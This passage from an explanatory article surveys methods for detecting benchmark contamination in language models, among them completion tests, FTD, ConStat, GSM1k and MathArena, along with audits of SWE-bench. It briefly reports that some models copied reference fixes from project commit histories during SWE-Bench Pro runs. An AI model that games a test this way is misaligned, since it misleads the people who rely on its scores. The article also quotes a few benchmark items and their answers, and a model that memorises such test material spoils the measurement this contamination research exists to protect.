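FTD then selects which items to keep using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for multiple tests. It sorts the n combined p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest j for which the j-th p-value is at most jα/n, and keeps the first j items. For five items with p-values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.60 and α = 0.10, the limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so FTD would keep the first three.

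Across three datasets and three models, between 8% and 10% of the items FTD kept were contaminated, compared with as many as 29% when items were selected using individual scores and ordinary thresholds. The researchers also fine-tuned two models on half of a benchmark, used FTD to select clean items, and compared how eight models ranked on those items with their ranking before contamination. In the main results, the two rankings were identical in three of four cases, and in the fourth their rank correlation was 0.94.

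The guarantee requires contaminated benchmark items to have the same distribution of scores as the reference texts, and the proof applies in the limit of many items. The researchers suggest building the reference set from sources such as Wikipedia pages that predate the model. But a maths question is not much like a Wikipedia page, so a low p-value could reflect the type of text rather than contamination. One of the three datasets in the main results is WikiMIA, where the difference in dates between seen and unseen passages probably makes the task easier.

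*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) controls the opposite error, the expected share of clean items among those a tester identifies as training data. This guarantee is more useful than FTD's for accusing a developer of training on particular items, but less useful for calculating a cleaner score.

Comparing several models is harder, because items absent from one model's training data may have been in another's. If a tester selects items separately for each model, the models answer different questions, and one may get an easier set. *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and Wei, 2026) addresses this by decontaminating the benchmark jointly for all the models being compared.

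## Asking a model to reproduce test questions and answers

A completion test needs only a model's output, not its token probabilities, so it also works on closed models. The tester gives the model the first part of a test item and compares its output with the rest of the item. If the rest is long and hard to predict and the model reproduces it word for word, the text was almost certainly in its training data.

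### How a completion test works

Suppose the test item is again "A baker sells 12 loaves an hour. How many loaves does the baker sell in 5 hours?" A tester who shows the model 60% of the item cuts it after the tenth word, so the model has to supply the last seven, "does the baker sell in 5 hours?" The tester usually sets the temperature to zero so that the result does not depend on random sampling.

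The strictest comparison is exact match, which requires the continuation to begin with the true remainder. ROUGE-L gives partial credit. It uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its usual form,

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

where L is the number of words in that subsequence, and m and n are the lengths of the two texts. If the model writes "will she sell in a day?", the common subsequence is "sell in" and the score is 4/13 = 0.31. If it writes "does the baker sell in 8 hours?", the score is 12/14 = 0.86. Testers often count anything from 0.75 up as a match, so this second continuation would pass. But a clean model could easily have written it, since the only word it could not have worked out is the number, which is wrong.

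### Naming the dataset in the prompt

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, developed one of the earliest versions of the test. They drew ten items from each part of a dataset and showed the model the beginning of each item, with its label if it had one. In the "guided instruction", they named the dataset and asked the model to finish the item exactly as it appeared there. In the "general instruction", they asked for a continuation without naming the dataset. They reasoned that only contamination could explain why naming the dataset would bring the continuations significantly closer to the originals.

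A simpler rule worked better. It counts a part of a dataset as contaminated if the guided instruction produces at least one exact match or two near-exact ones, with GPT-4 judging which are near-exact. Golchin and Surdeanu tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 14 parts of seven datasets. The rule gave the same result as two human experts on all 14 parts for GPT-4 and on 13 for GPT-3.5. The experts were applying the same rule to the model's continuations, so these figures measure agreement about what counts as a match, not accuracy in detecting contamination.

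Two other experiments used data that the models were known to have seen. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets, and it then exactly reproduced at least one item from each. GPT-4 also produced near-copies of GSM8K's training questions, which were in its training data according to OpenAI's technical report. The test can therefore detect when a model has seen a dataset, but neither experiment measured how often it wrongly flags a model that hasn't.

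Naming the dataset in a prompt can help a model reproduce a test item it hasn't memorised. One published match comes from WNLI, a set of pronoun puzzles. In the item, a dog chases a cat up a tree and "it" waits at the top. Given the guided instruction, which names the dataset, GPT-4 correctly completed the second sentence as "The cat waited at the top." WNLI's second sentences typically repeat part of the first with a noun in place of the pronoun, so a model that knew this format could write the sentence without having seen the item.

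### Qwen2.5 and the MATH-500 questions

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the completion test to Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba that does well on mathematics benchmarks. They used several benchmarks, including MATH-500, which contains 500 problems from the MATH test set. The table gives the share of problems that each model completed exactly after seeing the first 60% of each problem's text. AMC and AIME are US school competitions.

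| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It correctly completed the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the right answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B continued with a different question about divisors. There were no exact matches on the last two benchmarks, which are newer than the Qwen2.5 models.

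Wu and colleagues also measured how often a model reached the right answer after seeing only part of the question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 72.2% of MATH-500 problems when it saw the whole question and 53.6% when it saw 60% of it. They contrast the 53.6% with 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, but that model solved only 1.6% even with complete questions, because it had no post-training and the set-up did not suit it. The post-trained version, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, is a fairer comparison. Its accuracy fell from 43.6% to 15.0%, a loss of about two-thirds, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost about a quarter. The gap between the models is smaller than the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B implies, but a model should not be able to solve so many problems with 40% of the text missing.

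### Rereading the random-reward experiments

The finding changed how researchers interpreted a puzzling result in reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, a method that reinforces the better-rewarded answers in each group. When they rewarded answers at random, with a 50% chance for each, the model's MATH-500 score still rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. It rose by 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers, and by 24.1 points when they rewarded answers that matched a known wrong one. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse when trained with the random or wrong-answer rewards.

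Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model already had. Shao and colleagues suggested that this was a habit of writing solutions as Python code without running it. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%.

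Wu and colleagues argued that the training mainly brought out memorised answers. Their explanation, like that of Shao and colleagues, relies on clipping, which limits how far an update can move a token's probability, here to about 20% either way. Without clipping, the upward and downward pushes from random rewards should cancel out. But for a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, above the maximum possible probability of 1, so only the lower limit applies. Clipping therefore blocks some downward pushes but no upward ones, and the token's probability drifts up. Memorised answers contain many such high-probability tokens.

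To test this, the researchers used a program to generate new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps, then trained the same model on them. Accurate rewards improved its results steadily. Random rewards gave at most small and unstable gains, which shrank as the number of steps grew. Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500. But novelty is not the only difference between long decimal arithmetic and competition mathematics, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of contamination. The 2024 and 2025 AIME exams are more alike, though each has only 30 problems. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, whereas the rewards that ignored the correct answer changed the AIME 2025 score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

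Wu and colleagues also found a more ordinary source of the gain in the official chat template (the standard formatting around a user's message). Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the template and 72.2% without it. Training that only taught the model to handle the template could therefore add more than 21 points.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both clipping and contamination as explanations for the gains from random rewards. One of them works at Alibaba. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without it. A distilled Llama model, one trained on a stronger model's outputs, also improved with random rewards. Without clipping, its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps before training became unstable. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is smaller and possibly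 contaminated, did not make similar gains.

Chen and colleagues think strong models benefit because random rewards do them less harm. They calculate the expected loss of useful signal as c(G − c)/G, where c is the number of correct answers in a group of G. In a group of 16, this loss is 4 when half the answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. This explains why a strong model suffers less, but doesn't by itself explain why it improves. The distilled Llama is also a poor control for contamination, because the paper reports that the models behind it show contamination on MATH-500 too. The experiment is better evidence that the effect is not unique to Qwen.

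More recent work has not settled what causes the random-reward gains. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo 2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with a mathematics instruction. It interprets random-reward gains as the model becoming better able to use abilities it already has, which would not require memorised answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the cause an open question. The evidence that Qwen2.5 saw MATH-500 questions is much stronger than the evidence that this exposure caused the gains.

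### False flags and missed exposure

In November 2026, Anand, a researcher at Meta, measured how often completion tests flag questions a model cannot have seen, which Wu and colleagues had not done. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) ran the test on seven open-weight models, using MATH-500 and the 60 problems of AIME 2025 and 2026. All seven models are older than the 2026 problems, but three may have seen the 2025 ones.

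The number of words left to complete mattered a great deal. The table shows the share of MATH-500 problems whose completions reached a ROUGE-L of 0.75 after a 60% prefix. The last column counts only the flags that remained after a comparison with other model families.

| Model | All problems | 8 words or fewer left | 25 words or more left | After comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.6% | 31.5% | 5.5% | 11.4% |
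| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 14.6% | 20.2% | 3.6% | 5.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.8% | 15.7% | 0% | 1.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.8% | 9.6% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 9.4% | 17.4% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.6% | 13.5% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 8.0% | 11.8% | 0% | 1.6% |

When a model is shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, more than a third of the problems have eight words or fewer left, and these problems produced between 49% and 73% of each model's flags. Part of the reason is stock phrases like "Express your answer as a common fraction", which occurs 6,519 times in OLMo 2's training data. But when Anand compared each continuation with the endings of other problems of similar length, shared phrasing explained only 21% of the flags. He had predicted at least 30% before running the experiment. Most short endings seem to be predictable from the particular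 question, for example because they repeat a quantity it has just defined.

The AIME problems give a more direct measure of false positives. The seven models were tested on a total of 420 model-problem pairs. With a 60% prefix, ROUGE-L flagged nine pairs (2.1%) and exact match flagged none. With an 80% prefix, exact match flagged 36 (8.6%), and it still flagged 6.2% when Anand counted only the 2026 problems. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m + n", which may be all the model has to complete when given 80% of the text.

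These error rates do not undermine Wu and colleagues' main result, which used exact match with a 60% prefix. MATH-500 may have more predictable endings than AIME, so its false positive rate could be above zero. But in Anand's test, the models outside the Qwen2.5 family matched only 1% to 3% of MATH-500 endings exactly, far below the 54.6% in Wu and colleagues' result. The result for an 80% prefix is less reliable because Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which completed 65.8% of MATH-500 problems exactly, also completed five of the 30 problems in AIME 2025.

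Anand compared each model with models from other families on the same problem to separate predictable endings from memorised ones. A flag counted as specific to a model only if the median ROUGE-L of the other families' models was below 0.5. This removed about half the flags for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and most of them for every other model. Between 9.8% and 12.0% of problems remained flagged for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whether the prefix was 40%, 60% or 80%, which predictable endings would not explain. The method probably also removes some real recall, because it treats an ending as predictable if several families have memorised the problem, and two of the comparison families have close links to Qwen2.5.

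The audit also found signs that the test misses contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems exactly, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning it, completed only 2.6%. The fine-tuned model may still have benefited from the leaked problems after losing the ability to recite them, but Anand did not measure this. Similarly, in Wu and colleagues' results, the base version of Qwen3-14B completed 43.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly and the post-trained version only 7.4%. Post-training teaches a model to respond to a question instead of continuing it, so a completion test is a much weaker check on the finished models that most people use.

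Anand also tried to check Olmo 3 against its training data, but that data was not searchable, so he used OLMo 2's instead. He searched for a 15-word passage from the middle of each problem that was long enough, and found it for 183 of 346 problems. The test flagged Olmo 3 on one of the 28 problems whose passage occurred in a large collection of web text, and on 16 of the 163 whose passage occurred nowhere in the data he searched. The flags therefore seem to result more from predictable endings than from recall. The developers had removed benchmark matches from the later stages of Olmo 3's training, so it is unclear how much exposure the test could have found.

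Anand recommends prefixes of at most 60%, remainders of at least 15 words, and exact match in preference to ROUGE-L.

### Reference fixes in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model a report of a real bug or missing feature and the project's code from before the fix. The model has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. The reference answer, known as the gold patch, is the change that the project's developers made. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier version, with three engineers reviewing each task.

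OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. One reason was that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, which uses code from the Django project, the hidden tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. That knowledge could have come from Django's release notes rather than from the benchmark.

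OpenAI then built an automated system to test GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview for contamination. For every task, GPT-5 received the description, the gold patch and the tests. It had 15 turns to get the model being tested to reveal details, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and staff reviewed the examples that the company published.

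The published examples vary in strength. Given only a task's identifier and asked for the task's text and fix, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the changes to two patterns that check usernames, with the correct line numbers. This would be very hard to explain without exposure to the fix.

GPT-5.2 received an identifier and a hint that the code "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". It produced the gold patch's condition, "if username is None or password is None", including the password check, which the hint had not mentioned. OpenAI describes this as the exact gold patch, but the example shows only partial recall, because the model put the condition in a different place. There it would run before the code that looks for a username under another field name, so it could reject some valid logins.

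Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. The fix deleted those lines, so a model could have learned them from any copy of Astropy that predates the fix, and it would see them during the benchmark anyway. The example is therefore good evidence that the model knew the project's code but weak evidence that it knew the answer.

OpenAI reports that all the models it tested reproduced a gold patch or specific details of the task description for some tasks. It doesn't say how many tasks, so the examples show that exposure occurred but not how common it was. It also reports evidence that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but gives no figure. When it ran the same system on SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word.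 It recommended that developers report SWE-Bench Pro scores instead.

### Broken tasks are a separate problem

The February announcement also cited flawed tasks, a reason unrelated to training data. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details of the solution that the description did not specify. For example, one task in pylint, a code-checking tool, required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution with any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked features that the description did not mention. The remaining seven had other problems.

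The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Such flaws lower scores because they cause working solutions to be rejected, whereas contamination raises scores.

A model that has seen the fix for a flawed task knows the function name that the tests require, so it can pass where a better programmer without that knowledge would fail. Success on flawed tasks is therefore a useful sign of contamination, although a model may also guess a conventional name. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so recall on those tasks could have added at most 6.2 points to its score. Any inflation on ordinary tasks would be on top of that and can't be estimated from these figures.

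Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro was the replacement only briefly. In eight months, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit of those tasks. An automated filter selected 286 suspicious ones for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026.

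The reason for the withdrawal was broken tasks, not contamination. Some flaws, such as overly strict tests and misleading or incomplete instructions, lower scores, while tests that check too little raise them by letting incomplete fixes pass. The best model's pass rate of 80.3% means it solved 587 tasks, but the engineers marked all but 482 tasks as broken, so it must have passed at least 105 of the marked ones. Weak tests, good guesses and recall could all have contributed.

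A model may also reproduce an answer because it looked it up during the test, which is not training contamination. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the model-ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail that includes leakage checks, the unstated requirements of its tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

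### Why recall does not measure inflation or reveal intent

A model can recite a question and still answer it incorrectly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly completed six of the 30 AIME 2024 problems from a 60% prefix, but answered only four correctly when given the full problems. It may have seen some questions without their solutions, or learned the wording better than the answers. It would also have solved some of the recited problems without having seen them. The model recited 54.6% of MATH-500. Exposure would have inflated its overall score by about 16 points if it raised accuracy on those problems from 60% to 90%, but by less than three points if accuracy would already have been 85%.

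The recall rate can also change while the score stays the same. In tests by Wu and colleagues without a chat template, the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B both scored 74.0% on MATH-500, but the base version recited about six times as many problems.

A model's recall of test items is also weak evidence that its developer intended to train on them. Wu and colleagues point out that GitHub hosts benchmark problems with their official solutions, so a developer who scrapes the web at scale could easily collect MATH-500 by accident. The SWE-bench fixes are even harder to avoid, because they are part of the projects' own code. Any developer who trains on a recent copy of Django will include the reference answers to many of the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI found signs of exposure in models from three competing companies, including OpenAI itself. This fits a shared public source better than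 three separate decisions to cheat, but it does not rule out deliberate test-set training by any of them.

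## Comparing scores on familiar and unfamiliar questions

If a model's score reflects ability, the model should do about as well on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. To estimate how much a score is inflated, a tester can therefore write a new version of the benchmark and compare the model's scores on both versions. This requires only the model's answers, so it works on closed models. Unlike a search of the training data or a completion test, it measures the inflation, but it gives no direct evidence of what was in the training data.

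Suppose a model gets 85% of 1,000 published questions right and 77% of 1,000 new ones. The standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points, so chance alone would rarely produce an eight-point gap. But the gap is a fair estimate of how much the published score is inflated only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones, which is difficult to ensure.

### New test images for ImageNet

The best-known comparison of this kind predates large language models. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs central to progress in image recognition in the 2010s, and CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny images in ten classes. Researchers had competed on the original test images for almost a decade.

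The researchers repeated the original procedures for building the test sets as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs that had been uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period. Crowd workers then picked the photographs that fitted each category, following instructions based on the original ones. The new test sets had 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

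Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 83% to 72%. With 10,000 images, the 95% margin of error is at most about one point, so chance cannot explain the drop. Recht and colleagues divide it into three parts:

old accuracy − new accuracy = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

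The adaptivity gap is the advantage a model has on the old images because its developers tuned it against them or, in the extreme case, trained it on them. The distribution gap is the part of the drop in score that comes from systematic differences between the two sets, such as harder images in the new one.

The ranking of the models barely changed. On ImageNet, the new accuracy closely followed a straight line:

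new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

By this formula, models that scored 70% and 80% on the old images would score 57.5% and 68.6% on the new ones, so their difference would grow from 10 points to 11. The more accurate models lost slightly less. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, later models should have lost the most, because they had benefited from the most tuning. The researchers concluded that the drop came mainly from the distribution gap, though they could not rule out that tuning had raised every model's score by about the same amount.

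To see how much the choice of images matters, the researchers built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs. The sets differed in how often crowd workers had picked each image as an example of its category.

| New test set | Average share of workers who picked each image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Images picked by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
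| Most frequently picked images | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers reviewed all three sets and removed wrongly labelled images, yet average accuracy still varied by 14 points between the sets. This variation does not fully explain the original drop, because models did better on the old ImageNet images even though workers had picked those slightly less often (71%) than the images in the matched set.

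Harder questions can also produce different gaps for different models. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each classifier has a skill s and the difficulty of the images is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ²:

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose σ = 1 and the average difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5. The accuracy of a classifier with a skill of 1 falls from 76% to 64%, while that of a classifier with a skill of 2 falls only from 92% to 86%. Someone who looked only at the raw drops might suspect the weaker classifier of contamination, although neither had seen any of the images.

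Later work supported the finding about rankings. Researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that resembles ImageNet only in size. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the designs ranked exactly as they had on ImageNet, and each one's relative improvement over earlier designs was also the same. A double-digit drop on new questions is therefore possible without test-set training, and a stable ranking suggests that the new questions may be harder.

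### New school mathematics problems

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to language models. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, commissioned GSM1k, a new counterpart to GSM8K. Human annotators wrote the problems without help from language models, after seeing three GSM8K problems with a similar number of steps. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem for which the answers differed. After a quality audit and a final selection to match the numerical size of GSM8K's answers, 1,205 of the 2,108 original problems remained.

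The researchers found little difference between GSM8K and GSM1k. Annotators who had to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a timed test, 14 annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 GSM1k problems. The timed test is weak evidence because, with so few people solving about four problems each, it could easily miss a moderate difference in difficulty. The result suggests that GSM1k may be slightly easier, in which case comparing models' scores on the two sets would underestimate how inflated their GSM8K scores are.

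The largest drop in accuracy from GSM8K to GSM1k was eight points. For a model with about 80% accuracy, the standard error of the difference is roughly 1.6 points, so an eight-point drop is clearly real, but a two-point drop could be chance. Patterns within a model family are more informative than single results. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time showed little or no drop.

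Models with larger drops also tended to assign higher probability to GSM8K's test questions. The rank correlation was about 0.6, which suggests that some models had partly memorised the questions. These models had still learned some mathematics. Phi-2's score fell six points, but it solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters.

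A gap near zero is good evidence that a model's score is sound, but it does little to show that the model never saw the test questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the leading models either had cleaner training data or were good enough at arithmetic that seeing the questions made no difference. They favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of inflation, and Mistral is unlikely to have removed test questions only from the training data of its largest model.

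The researchers kept GSM1k private at first but promised to publish it by June 2025. Once a replacement test is public, developers can train on it, so it gradually becomes less useful for this kind of comparison.

### Estimating the expected score with ConStat

It is hard to match two benchmarks exactly in difficulty, so it may be better to measure the difference and correct for it. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) does this with a set of reference models. It defines contamination as a score that is significantly higher, relative to other models, than the model's performance on a similar benchmark would predict. It therefore tests for inflated scores from any cause, including repeated tuning against the benchmark.

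The tester first gives both benchmarks to the reference models. Suppose there are five, with these invented scores:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published benchmark | 42% | 55% | 53% | 68% | 80% |
| New benchmark | 36% | 47% | 50% | 60% | 74% |

ConStat sorts each row separately and pairs the scores by rank. The lowest new score, 36%, goes with the lowest published score, 42%. The other pairs are 47% and 53%, 50% and 55%, 60% and 68%, and 74% and 80%. Models B and C rank differently on the two benchmarks, so for them the paired scores come from different models. The method then fits a smooth curve H through the pairs by minimising

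Σ (yₖ − H(xₖ))² + λ ∫ H″(x)² dx

where xₖ is a new-benchmark score and yₖ is the published-benchmark score paired with it. The first term keeps the curve close to the pairs, and the second penalises sharp bends.

The curve converts a model's score on the new benchmark into an expected score on the published one:

estimated inflation = actual published score − H(new score)

Suppose a model scores 78% on the published benchmark and 55% on the new one. If we connect the pairs with straight lines instead of the smooth curve, 55% is halfway between 50% and 60%, so the expected published score is halfway between 55% and 68%, or 61.5%. The raw gap is 23 points, but 6.5 of those come from the new benchmark being harder, which leaves an estimated inflation of 16.5 points. A second model that scores 66% and 60% has a raw gap of six points but no sign of inflation, because its expected published score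 is 68%.

To test whether the estimate could be due to chance, ConStat uses bootstrapping. It repeatedly redraws the questions and the reference models at random, with replacement, and calculates the inflation again each time. In its simplest form, the lower 95% confidence bound is

2 × average estimate − 95th percentile of the estimates

If the estimates average 16.5 points and their 95th percentile is 24, the lower bound is twice the average minus the 95th percentile, or nine points. The test flags the model because this bound is above zero. The p-value is the share of estimates that are more than twice the average, so if two of 1,000 estimates are above 33, p = 0.002.

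#### How the choice of new questions affects the result

A model's score on a benchmark it may have trained on can be compared with its score on rephrased versions of the questions, new questions of the same type, or a different benchmark for the same skill. Rephrased questions detect only inflation that depends on the exact wording. New questions of the same type also detect inflation that comes from learning the answers to specific problems, however they are worded. A different benchmark detects the most inflation, but a difference in scores may have nothing to do with contamination.

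Dekoninck and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B and Phi-2 on half of the questions in each of four benchmarks, in either original or rephrased form. They used the other half to measure the true inflation. Using new questions written by GPT-4 Turbo, ConStat flagged 98% of the 61 contaminated models they analysed. The one it missed had a true inflation of only about five points. ConStat's estimates correlated closely with the true inflation, with an r² of 0.94.

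Rephrased questions were less effective, detecting 89% of the 46 models trained on the original wording. For GSM8K, new questions gave estimates of inflation that were on average 2.28 times as large as those from rephrased questions, so the rephrased benchmark missed more than half of the inflation. A model that has learned the answer to a leaked question can often still use it when the wording changes.

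#### Results on public models

The researchers then tested each of their 20 reference models against the others. They found no significant results with rephrased questions, but five with new questions of the same type after correcting for multiple tests.

| Model | Benchmark | Score | Estimated inflation | Lower 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | ARC | 69.0% | 7.6 points | 4.6 points |
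| Llama 3 70B | HellaSwag | 86.5% | 3.1 points | 1.2 points |
| Llama 2 70B, post-trained | HellaSwag | 85.6% | 3.6 points | 1.6 points |
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 39.0% | 8.3 points | 4.5 points |
| Mistral 7B | HellaSwag | 83.7% | 3.1 points | 1.3 points |

The GSM8K result for Mistral 7B agrees with the GSM1k study, which used different new questions, so either result is less likely to come from a peculiarity of one replacement set. Outside the reference group, Yi-34B's scores were inflated by an estimated six points or so on both ARC and HellaSwag. Among six sizes of Qwen 1.5, only the four-billion-parameter model had a significant result of this type, at 5.4 points on GSM8K.

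Each estimate measures inflation only relative to the reference models. If most of them had also trained on HellaSwag questions, the curve would already include some inflation and the estimates would be too low. This makes false accusations less likely, but it also prevents ConStat from detecting contamination that affects all models equally.

Scores can be inflated even when no questions have leaked. The three leading seven-billion-parameter models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, all had GSM8K scores inflated by about seven points. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that selection could be the cause. The leaderboard listed thousands of models, and developers often merged existing models and kept the combinations with the best benchmark scores.

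### Comparing confidence on rephrased questions

*PaCoST* (2024) also uses rephrased questions but compares the model's confidence instead of its accuracy. A second model rewrites each question, and the tester measures how confident the model under test is in its answer to each version. Consistently higher confidence on the original wording suggests exposure. A t-test on the differences, like the one in the sharded order test, can detect a change too small to affect many answers. For example, an average difference of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.15 across 400 questions gives t ≈ 2.7 and p ≈ 0.004.

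The method detected contamination in two models that had been deliberately fine-tuned on benchmark items and gave no significant results for the original versions. However, a difference in confidence doesn't measure how much contamination inflated a model's score, since a model can be more confident in an answer it would have got right anyway. Awkward paraphrases could also lower a clean model's confidence. A model that has learned a question's content as well as its wording may show little difference, as with ConStat's rephrased benchmarks.

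### Competitions held after a model's release

Mathematics competitions regularly produce new questions that experts have already checked. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on these questions within hours or days of a contest, usually before any developer could have trained on them. It evaluates more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions, and each model answers every problem four times.

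To look for inflated scores on older contests, they compared results on the 2024 and 2025 versions of AIME and of HMMT, a university-organised tournament for school students. They used human entrants' results to correct for changes in difficulty. For example, if the top 10% of entrants scored at least 60% one year and 50% the next, a model at that level should also lose ten points. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than their 2025 results would predict. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, the gap was about 40 points. Gaps on HMMT were much smaller, which the researchers attribute to HMMT being less prominent and so less likely to be in training data.

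For most individual models, this is weaker evidence than it looks. AIME has only 30 problems a year, and repeating each problem four times does not add new ones. If a model gets half the problems right and answers each one the same way every time, the standard error is about nine points for one year and 13 for the difference between two. Testing many models doesn't help much either, because they all answered the same problems. If the 2025 problems happened to be harder for AI than for people, every model would appear to have an inflated 2024 score. The result for QwQ-32B-Preview is more convincing because it differs from other models' results on the same problems. The completion tests by Wu and colleagues also support contamination, since Qwen2.5 models reproduced some AIME 2024 problems but none from 2025.

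New contests can also contain familiar problems. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT 2025 problem already online. The first AIME problem, for instance, resembled a Quora question about the number bases b in which b + 7 divides 9b + 7. These were mostly easier problems, and the researchers believe they did not affect the overall results. But eight problems are more than a quarter of the 30-problem AIME. If models benefited from the earlier versions, their 2025 scores were too high, and the comparison would underestimate inflation on the 2024 exam.

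The method also becomes less informative as models improve. GPT-5 scored 95% on AIME 2025, so contamination could raise its score on an equally hard older exam by at most five points. In 2025, the researchers expected models to solve nearly all problems in answer-only contests as early as 2026. The comparison would then need harder competitions.

### Other explanations for a gap

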